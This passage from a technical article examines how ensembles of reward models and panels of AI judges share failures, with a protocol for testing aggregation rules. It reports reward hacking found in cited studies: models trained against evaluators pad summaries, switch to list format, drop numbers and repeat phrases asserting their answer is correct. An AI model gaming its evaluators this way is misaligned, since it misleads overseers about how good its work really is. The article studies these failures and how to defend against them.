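(The row for the mean assumes failures so large that one is enough to ruin the average. It improves slightly because sharing concentrates the same number of failures on fewer candidates.)

The chance that a pool of 1,000 candidates contains one on which the median fails is about 1 per cent if the proxies fail independently, but 63 per cent with the shared failures. Replacing the median with the minimum, or adding more proxies that share the same failures, would barely change the 63 per cent figure.

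The correlation between two of these proxies barely reflects their shared failures. If everyday errors are independent with a variance of 1 and a failure adds 10 points to both scores, the correlation is only about 0.05.

Pairwise measures can also hide how many proxies fail at once. Suppose the shared failures affect two proxies at a time, and each of the ten pairs fails together on one candidate in 1,000. Each proxy still fails on 1 per cent of candidates, and any two of them fail together about as often as before. But the median now fails on only about one candidate in 4,400, and the minimum on fewer than one in a million. The useful quantity is therefore the number of proxies that fail on each candidate.

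### Counting joint failures

The check requires candidates with trusted labels, because the scores alone cannot separate V from C. The first step is to remove anything a proxy adds to the scores of all answers to the same prompt, such as the Bradley–Terry offset. Subtracting the trusted value from each remaining score then gives the errors. Each proxy needs a threshold, and a sensible one is an error large enough to lift an ordinary candidate above the best candidate. The last step is to count, for each candidate, how many proxies have errors above their thresholds.

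For 10,000 labeled candidates, the example above would give these average counts:

| Proxies that fail on the candidate | Independent failures | A tenth shared by all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,510 | 9,548 |
| 1 | 480 | 434 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

The two columns nearly match in the first three rows, and only the last row shows that the proxies share extreme errors. Real proxies have different failure rates, but one can still get the comparison column by shuffling each proxy's errors separately among the candidates and counting again. Shuffling removes any link between the proxies without changing the tail of each proxy's error distribution.

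Finding no joint failures is weak evidence unless the sample is large. If N labeled candidates contain none, the true rate could be as high as about 3/N, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 3,000 labels, that is one in 1,000, which allows the 63 per cent risk calculated above for a pool of 1,000. Lowering that bound to about 10 per cent would take roughly 30,000 labels with no joint failures.

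If true values vary little, labeling only the top-scoring candidates takes much less work, as it does when measuring tails. Here the candidates should be ranked by their median score, because an overestimate shared by most of the proxies raises the median. If one labels the top 100 of 10,000 candidates, the failure rate is the number of shared failures divided by 10,000, not 100.

Mistakes in the expert labels look exactly like shared errors. An expert error rate of one in 1,000 could produce the whole last row of the table, so it is worth getting a second label for every candidate on which most of the proxies seem to fail.

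When proxies pick from a list of answers, we can similarly count how often two of them choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this for hundreds of models. One pair with no publicly known connection agreed on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and more accurate models tended to share more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models. This suggests that the models share much of their error, but a correlation does not show how often they made their worst errors together.

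Finally, one has to repeat the count on candidates produced under optimization, including the winners of many best-of-n draws or, for reinforcement learning, answers from several stages of training. A modest amount of training could turn a rare shared failure into a language model's usual behavior. Suppose shared failures make up one in 1,000 of the model's ordinary answers. Training that raises their share to one half adds a KL divergence of only about 2.8 nats. For comparison, best-of-1,000 selection can add up to 5.9 nats, by the bound ln n − (n − 1)/n that Eisenstein and colleagues quote.

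### Five reward models with different seeds

The experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, first released in 2023 and published in 2024, are still among the most informative about whether reward models share errors. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding anything false. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences, while those for the third learned to judge whether one text supports another.

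The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. They could then compare ensembles of five separately pretrained models with ensembles of five that shared the same pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

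They first measured how far one model's errors carry over to another. One of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries and on average scored its choice 2.88. Models with the same pretraining scored these choices 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. The choosing model's score was thus 0.53 higher than the score from models with different pretraining, and just over half of this excess also appeared in models with the same pretraining. The comparison cannot detect errors that all the models share, because such errors raise all three scores.

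The next table shows the results of using ensembles to select the best of 64 summaries. The win rate is the percentage of posts for which a still larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one generated without selection.

| Score used for selection | Smallest models | Middle size | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, separate pretraining | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 |
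| Median, separate pretraining | 71.5 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Minimum, separate pretraining | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Mean, shared pretraining | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |

With the largest models, separate pretraining improved the result of the mean rule by 2.7 points. The best and worst rules for the separately pretrained models differed by 1.7 points, so the source of the proxies mattered at least as much as the rule for combining them. The minimum did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest models. On the assistant task, the mean was best at every size.

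The mean's good results suggest that lone extreme errors were not a serious problem, as one would expect if the tails are light, but they are weak evidence about rare errors. Each post had 320 scores, five for each of its 64 summaries. If one score in 10,000 were wildly too high, only about 3 per cent of posts would be affected, and the mean's win rate would change by a few points at most.

Reinforcement learning optimizes the score harder, and the ensembles sometimes failed under it. With the smallest reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the average score from the larger model from −0.46 to −1.78 after training on a single reward model. The score fell from −0.34 to −0.82 with the mean of five separately pretrained models, and from −0.32 to −0.87 with their median. If overestimates by single models had caused the decline, the score should have fallen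 less with the median than with the mean. Errors shared by several models are a more likely explanation, though the paper does not report how many proxies failed on each summary.

With separately pretrained ensembles of the largest reward models, scores from the first judge, the larger reward model, showed no such decline. But scores from the second judge, which had not been trained on the preference data, fell as training moved further from the original model. This would be expected if the first judge shared some of the ensemble's errors, since both had learned from the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Coste and colleagues, who used artificial labels, had been more optimistic.

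### Reward hacks that the ensemble shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained models differed sharply from both the original model and the human preference data. They found five such changes, for models trained on the mean of a separately pretrained ensemble and for models trained on its individual members:

- On the assistant task, about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were in list format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share rose to about 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
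- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- The longest stretch of text that these summaries had in common with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles became much shorter.
- They also left out most numbers, which makes a summary less likely to contain a mistake but also less useful.

In the notation above, each proxy adds a bonus b_i for a feature such as length. Suppose the bonuses for the same extra length are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points. Ignoring other errors, the mean and the median both add 0.4 and the minimum adds 0.2, so training makes the summaries longer under any of these rules. Human raters slightly preferred longer summaries, so the bonus was partly justified, but training extended it far beyond the lengths the raters had seen. According to the researchers, the proxies in an ensemble tend to give different scores to borderline cases similar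 to their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data.

These shared errors need not be extreme. If about 8 per cent of the original model's answers were lists, as in the preference data, raising the share to 50 per cent requires a KL divergence of only about 0.6 nats. A small bonus that applies to many answers is enough to produce that shift. The hacks therefore show that the proxies shared errors, but not that those errors were heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in two reward models, but they examined each model separately, which cannot reveal whether the models fail together.

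Proxies can share an error that ordinary correlation doesn't reveal. During training on TL;DR, the researchers regularly sampled five summaries for each post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell, especially between models with separate pretraining, so the models' errors seemed to be getting more independent. Yet the models still shared a bias toward long summaries. This bias probably didn't show up in the correlation because once all five summaries of a post are long, length no longer affects their ranking.

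### A panel of four evaluators

A more recent experiment used evaluators from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics without using the correct answers. An evaluator was shown each solution and asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent.

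When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model being trained and fixed versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The model had learned templates that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answers were wrong.

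A heavy upper tail cannot explain this collapse. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and no evaluator can give a large positive reward. Averaging logarithms also gives low probabilities a lot of weight. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 from four undecided evaluators at 0.5. One very low probability was therefore enough to make a solution unattractive, and the wrong solutions apparently received too few of them. The researchers did not test the median, but it would probably have failed as well, since it discards a single low probability.

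Showing the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the problems worked much better. Accuracy remained stable with 10 per cent of the problems and declined only slightly with 1 per cent. Rentschler and Roberts think that the known answers anchor what the evaluator treats as correct. Using the logarithm of the evaluator's probability as the reward may also help. If an evaluator that has been shown the answer gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9. If this happens on 1 per cent of the problems, it lowers the average reward by 0.069. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 on the other problems adds only 0.041 to the average.

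The experiment covered one small model on one kind of problem, and the trained model was also on the panel. The paper doesn't report how often the four evaluators failed together before training, so it is unclear whether counting joint failures on ordinary solutions would have given any warning.

### Adding a proxy that fails for different reasons

If the count shows that proxies share their failures, the best remedy is a proxy of another kind, such as running a program instead of asking a sixth model to read it. Its benefit depends on how its score is combined with the others. In the example where shared failures affect one candidate in 1,000, taking the median of all six scores would change almost nothing, because when the five original proxies fail together, the median still falls among their scores.

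A better rule is to take the median of the five related proxies, then the lower of that median and the new proxy's score. If the new proxy fails independently on 1 per cent of candidates, it and the median fail together on about one in 100,000. The chance that the combined score fails on at least one candidate in a pool of 1,000 then falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Even a new proxy that fails on 10 per cent of candidates would reduce it to about 10 per cent. The minimum of all six scores would protect just as well against overestimates, but an error in any one score could then lead to a good candidate being rejected, whereas under the two-step rule only an error in the new proxy's score could do so on its own.

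The calculation depends on the new proxy failing independently of the old ones, which a different developer or method does not guarantee. For example, a test suite written by a language model may omit the same unusual inputs that the language models reading the code overlook. The joint-failure count therefore has to include the new proxy, especially on the candidates that the other five all overrate.

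## Testing the choice on panels of AI judges

Ordinary samples of labeled candidates contain few extreme errors, so several aggregators can look equally good on them. A test can include more of these errors by replacing a known share of real scores with bad ones, then measuring how far each aggregator's result moves from the trusted labels. In *RoPoLL*, published in June 2026, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky did this with AI judges.

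*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed a panel of several smaller judges instead of one large judge, and combined their scores by taking the average or the maximum. *RoPoLL* keeps the panel but replaces the average with the geometric median, which extends the median to judges that grade several attributes at once.

### How one biased judge moves the mean

The test uses a model of errors that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Most of the time, with probability 1 − α, each judge's score comes from a distribution with finite variance centered on the true value. With probability α, it comes from some other, arbitrary distribution. The model covers judges that sometimes return zero and judges that sometimes give everything top marks.

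The mean of N judges then differs from the true value V, on average, by

(1/N) · Σ α_i · (m_i − V),

where m_i is the average score that judge i gives when it fails. Suppose one of three judges fails on 10 per cent of candidates and is then 300 points too high. The mean is 10 points too high on average. Because m_i can be any number, this bias has no upper limit, however many judges there are.

That result is less alarming if the size of the error is fixed, because adding sound judges then reduces its effect on the mean. In a panel of 30, the same fault raises the mean by only 1 point. A bounded scale also limits the bias. If every judge fails on 10 per cent of candidates and all scores lie between 0 and 4, the bias is at most 0.4 points. But in a panel of three, a single failure can move one candidate's mean by up to 1.33 points, which may be enough to change the winner.

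### The geometric median

Many judges grade several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so each returns a list of scores that can be treated as a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With only one attribute, it is the ordinary median. The coordinate-wise median is a simpler alternative that takes the median of each attribute separately.

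*RoPoLL* illustrates the geometric median with two attributes graded from 0 to 5. Both true values are 2.5. Three sound judges give scores close to these values, and a fourth gives 0 and 5. Each of the fourth judge's scores is a possible grade, but together they lie 3.54 points from the true values.

No formula gives the geometric median directly, so a program finds it with the Weiszfeld iteration:

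1. Start from the mean of the judges' points.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current point. (A small minimum distance prevents division by zero.)
3. Move to the weighted mean, and repeat until the point stops moving.

If the three sound judges all give 2.5 and 2.5, the mean is 0.88 points from the truth. The faulty judge is three times as far from the mean as the others, so its share of the weight falls from 25 to 10 per cent. In the next two rounds it falls to 3.6 and then 1.2 per cent, and the result converges on the truth.

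The example is meant to show an advantage over the coordinate-wise median, but that rule also returns 2.5 and 2.5 here. In other cases, the coordinate-wise median is more accurate than the geometric median. Suppose the correct scores are (2.5, 2.5) and three judges give (2.5, 2.5), (0, 2.5) and (2.5, 5), so two judges each misjudge a different attribute. The coordinate-wise median is exactly right, while the geometric median misses by 0.75 and the mean by 1.18.

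If two of three judges' points are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median of all three is within about 1.15r of it, wherever the third point lies. *RoPoLL* combines this guarantee with a bound on how often enough judges are sound, but the resulting theorem is weak for small panels. For three independent judges, the probability of success that it guarantees is at most 31 per cent.

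### The experiment and its results

The researchers used 13 judges with downloadable weights, ranging from 4 to 675 billion parameters, and three datasets. In HelpSteer 2, trained people rated 1,000 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated 1,000 answers from 1 to 5 on four attributes. HelpSteer 3 provides human preferences between two answers, converted to a single number from −4 to 4, and the researchers used only 100 examples from it.

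They formed four panels of three judges and replaced each judge's scores on each answer independently, at rates from 0 to 50 per cent. The table summarizes the results, with errors given as root-mean-square differences from the reference labels.

| Replacement scores | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Geometric median's error up to 6.4% higher than the mean's, typically 0.9% |
| Zero on every attribute | Mean and geometric median within 0.3 points of each other |
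| Mirror image of the label (a 1 becomes a 3) | Mean and geometric median within 0.3 points of each other |
| Lowest or highest grade on each attribute, at random | Geometric median best, at every rate from 10% up |
| Label plus 10, plus a Cauchy error scaled to twice the width of the score range | Mean's error 10 to 1,000 times larger; both medians about equal |
| Label plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.8, kept within the scale | Mean slightly best |

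The last row is a control, which confirms that the robust rules have no advantage against mild, unbiased errors. All three rules became more accurate as more of the judges' scores were replaced with noisy labels, so the labels must have been closer to the truth than the judges' own scores.

With zeros, the medians do little better than the mean because the injected errors agree with each other. At a rate of 30 per cent, two or more of the three judges return zero for 22 per cent of answers, and the median is then zero as well. Suppose that sound judges are exactly right and that failed ones all miss by the same amount in the same direction. The median of three then has a smaller root-mean-square error than the mean only if fewer than one score in six is bad. With five judges, the limit is just under one in four. (The paper explains the similar results by saying that these corruptions leave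 the average score unchanged, but replacing scores with zeros clearly lowers it.)

With random extremes injected at a rate of 30 per cent, the panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 under the geometric median and about 1.45 under the mean. The largest single judge, with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55. Comparing a panel with a single judge under this corruption favors the panel, because a single judge has no other scores to offset an injected error.

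The geometric median's lead over the coordinate-wise median probably comes from answers on which two of the three judges failed. On any one attribute, two judges giving random extreme scores agree half the time, and the coordinate-wise median then takes the score they share. The geometric median uses each judge's whole list of scores, and two random lists rarely match on every attribute. If the true score is 2 on all five attributes and the third judge is exactly right, the typical error is 3.2 points for the coordinate-wise median, 2.1 for the mean and 1.8 for the geometric median.

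### What the corruption leaves out

The Cauchy results matter least in practice, though they look the most dramatic. With 40 per cent corruption on HelpSteer 2, the mean had an error of 4,951 and the geometric median had an error of 9.2. A few huge draws determine the mean's error, so another run could give a very different figure. The geometric median also failed, since its error was more than twice the width of the 0-to-4 scale. At that corruption rate, two or more of the three judges are corrupt on 35 per cent of answers, and two corrupt judges can defeat any median.

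Most of the injected Cauchy scores also lie outside the scale. For a true value of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, about 94 per cent of them do. A range check would catch these bad scores on each attribute, and would find at least one in nearly every list of five. Capping the scores instead would limit the damage from one bad judge to 1.33 points per attribute, even under the mean. The comparison is relevant to unbounded reward models, but for an AI judge with a fixed scale, a range check is a higher priority than a geometric median.

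For selection, the most important corruption is a poor answer receiving a high score that is still within the scale. The mirror-image scores include such cases, but what the researchers call sycophancy, where a judge rates everything near the top, appears only in a two-attribute simulation. The experiment measures distance from the labels, and a rule with a small average error can still pick a bad winner from a large pool.

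The larger limitation is that the researchers injected errors at random. But an optimizer can find weaknesses that several judges share, as in the reward hacks that whole ensembles accepted. The researchers say the most important next step is to test on naturally occurring failures in a real alignment task.

### How often judges fail, and whether they fail together

Some failures occurred without any injection, because the program that reads the scores recorded zeros when a judge's reply was malformed. This happened on average for 0.6 per cent of answers in HelpSteer 2 and 3.4 per cent in HelpSteer 3, and never in UltraFeedback. The highest rate was 33 per cent, for a model with 4 billion parameters, but that figure comes from only 100 examples. The other rates are far below one in six, so the median is a sensible defense against such failures if they are independent.

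*RoPoLL* also measured whether judges tend to be wrong on the same answers. The researchers counted a judge as failing on an answer if its scores lay more than a set distance from the label. When they set the distance so that 10 per cent of all scores fell outside it, the average correlation between two judges' failures was 0.47 on HelpSteer 2 and 0.45 on UltraFeedback. If all judges fail equally often, this means that two judges fail together on about 5 per cent of answers, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent.

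Correlation between the judges' failures weakens the case for the median of three. If each judge fails independently on 10 per cent of answers, two or more of the three fail on 2.8 per cent. With the measured correlation, two or more fail on at least 5 per cent. The injected errors were independent, so at a given failure rate the experiment made panels look safer than they are.

A correlation of γ also limits how much averaging helps. Averaging N such judges reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2. In the experiment, accuracy improved up to three judges and then levelled off.

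Other panels show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the labels for those items may be mistaken, but where the labels are right, no method of choosing among the judges' verdicts could have produced the correct one.

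### Two panels that use the median

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models as lawyers who interview a simulated client and then write a memo. Three AI judges check each interview and memo against a list of requirements, and the benchmark reports the median of their scores. The researchers compared this median with the mean for 168,383 sets of three scores.

The choice of rule often mattered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two rules differed by 0.035 to 0.066 on average, depending on the measure. For the two measures that require the most professional judgment, switching rules would have changed about half of the scores by more than 0.05. The largest difference was 0.33, which occurs when two judges give a 1 and the third gives a 0.

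These figures show how much the rules disagree but not which is more accurate. The researchers checked the panel against legal experts, and its verdicts matched the experts' majority on 95.5 per cent of 422 requirements. But the median of three totals can differ from the result of a majority vote on each requirement. If each judge accepts a different two of three requirements, all three totals are 0.67 and so is their median, while the majority accepts every requirement.

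A judge does not score models from its own company, and for those models the benchmark takes the mean of the two remaining scores instead of the median. A single faulty judge can therefore shift the scores of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including the top-ranked one, while the median protects the scores of other models.

The second panel rates medical answers for harm, so a high score is bad. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score 2,849 answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. They took the median of the five scores for each kind and flagged an answer as critical if any median reached 0.4. The judges differed widely. One judge's scores for social harm averaged twice the panel's mean, and another's scores for false or missing information averaged 0.4 times the panel's mean.

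The paper claims that two unreliable judges cannot corrupt the verdict, because the median of all five scores equals the median of the three reliable ones. The two medians are equal if one unreliable judge scores too high and the other too low, but not if both err in the same direction. Suppose the reliable judges give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, with a median of 0.2, and the other two give 1. The median of all five is then 0.5, so the panel flags an answer that the reliable judges would have passed. Two unreliable judges out of five can push the median to the edge of the range of the other three scores, but not beyond it.

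In one of the paper's examples, four of the five judges appear to have made the same error. A model diagnosed typhoid fever in a girl with textbook symptoms who had just returned from Indonesia. The judges scored the answer 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 for informational harm, so the median was 0.6 and the panel flagged it. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that this may be a false alarm. The mean, 0.54, would also have flagged the answer. The one low score came from the model that wrote the answer, so a cautious user would have had good reason to distrust that score.

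There are no labels from doctors to check the panel's verdicts against, so their accuracy is unknown. When a program could not read a score, it asked the same judge again in a simpler format, up to twice. These retries supplied 2.2 per cent of all scores and left none missing. However, the simplest format turned a rating of "high" into exactly 0.4, so three such replies were enough to flag an answer.

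### A test protocol

Testing one's own proxies requires trusted labels for several candidates per prompt, because selection depends on how the candidates for each prompt are ranked. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which always picking the best of four answers yields an average quality of 0.90 and picking at random yields 0.74. A judge that gives all four answers the same top grade does no better than random choice. Afrin and Shihab warn that a judge held back from the panel is not necessarily independent of it, so using that judge's grades as trusted labels is risky.

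The test on clean scores starts by handling missing and out-of-range scores as the finished system will. Each rule then picks a winner for every prompt, and the test compares the winners' average true value across rules. A robust rule fails if it lowers that average by more than one will accept in exchange for protection. The penalty of up to 6.4 per cent in *RoPoLL* is a rough guide, although it refers to errors in the scores, not the quality of the winners. If the best single proxy beats every rule, the panel itself needs attention.

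A test for one-sided corruption raises one proxy's score to the top of its scale on a small, random share of candidates. The share starts at the failure rate found in real use, then rises to several times that rate. For a proxy without a fixed scale, the test adds errors as large as the biggest ones in the labeled sample, then errors ten times as large. The sign of failure is that corrupted candidates make up a larger share of the winners than of the pool, which means the rule is selecting for the error. An example is a raised score on 3 per cent of candidates but 20 per cent of winners.

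The next step is to restore the scores and lower one proxy's score on each chosen candidate to the bottom of its scale. A rule fails this test if the best candidates stop winning and the winners' true value falls. The mean is likely to have trouble with errors in both directions, and the minimum mainly with downward errors. The two directions are tested separately because random errors in both directions can partly cancel in an average and hide the problem.

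**Joint corruption.** This test raises the scores of two proxies on the same candidates, then three, and so on until all are raised. Every rule must fail when all the proxies are wrong together, so if one seems to survive, the injected errors are too small or the test contains a mistake. The test also shows how many scores must be raised before corrupted candidates start to win under each rule, which can be compared with the count of real joint failures.

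That count gives the chance that a pool of the intended size contains a candidate on which the rule breaks. The rule fails this step if that chance is too high for the intended use, even if the rule passed every test with a single bad proxy.

**Best-of-n with rising n.** This test uses the real errors that selection finds instead of injected ones. For each prompt, it selects the candidate with the highest combined score from pools of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates, or up to the largest pool the finished system will use. Only the winners need trusted labels, which keeps the cost down. A plot of the winners' combined and trusted scores against n shows failure most clearly when the combined score keeps rising while the trusted score falls. If the trusted score only levels off, larger pools are wasted effort, or the pool may already contain few better candidates.

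Good results on pairs of answers cannot replace this step. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges had to score a verified piece of work above flawed versions of it. They were less accurate with four to seven flawed versions than with one.

The number of prompts determines which failures the test can detect. If the winners' trusted scores have a standard deviation of 1, their average over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. If one winner in 100 is a disaster, about 300 prompts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, the comparison between combined and trusted scores is worth repeating at several stages of training.
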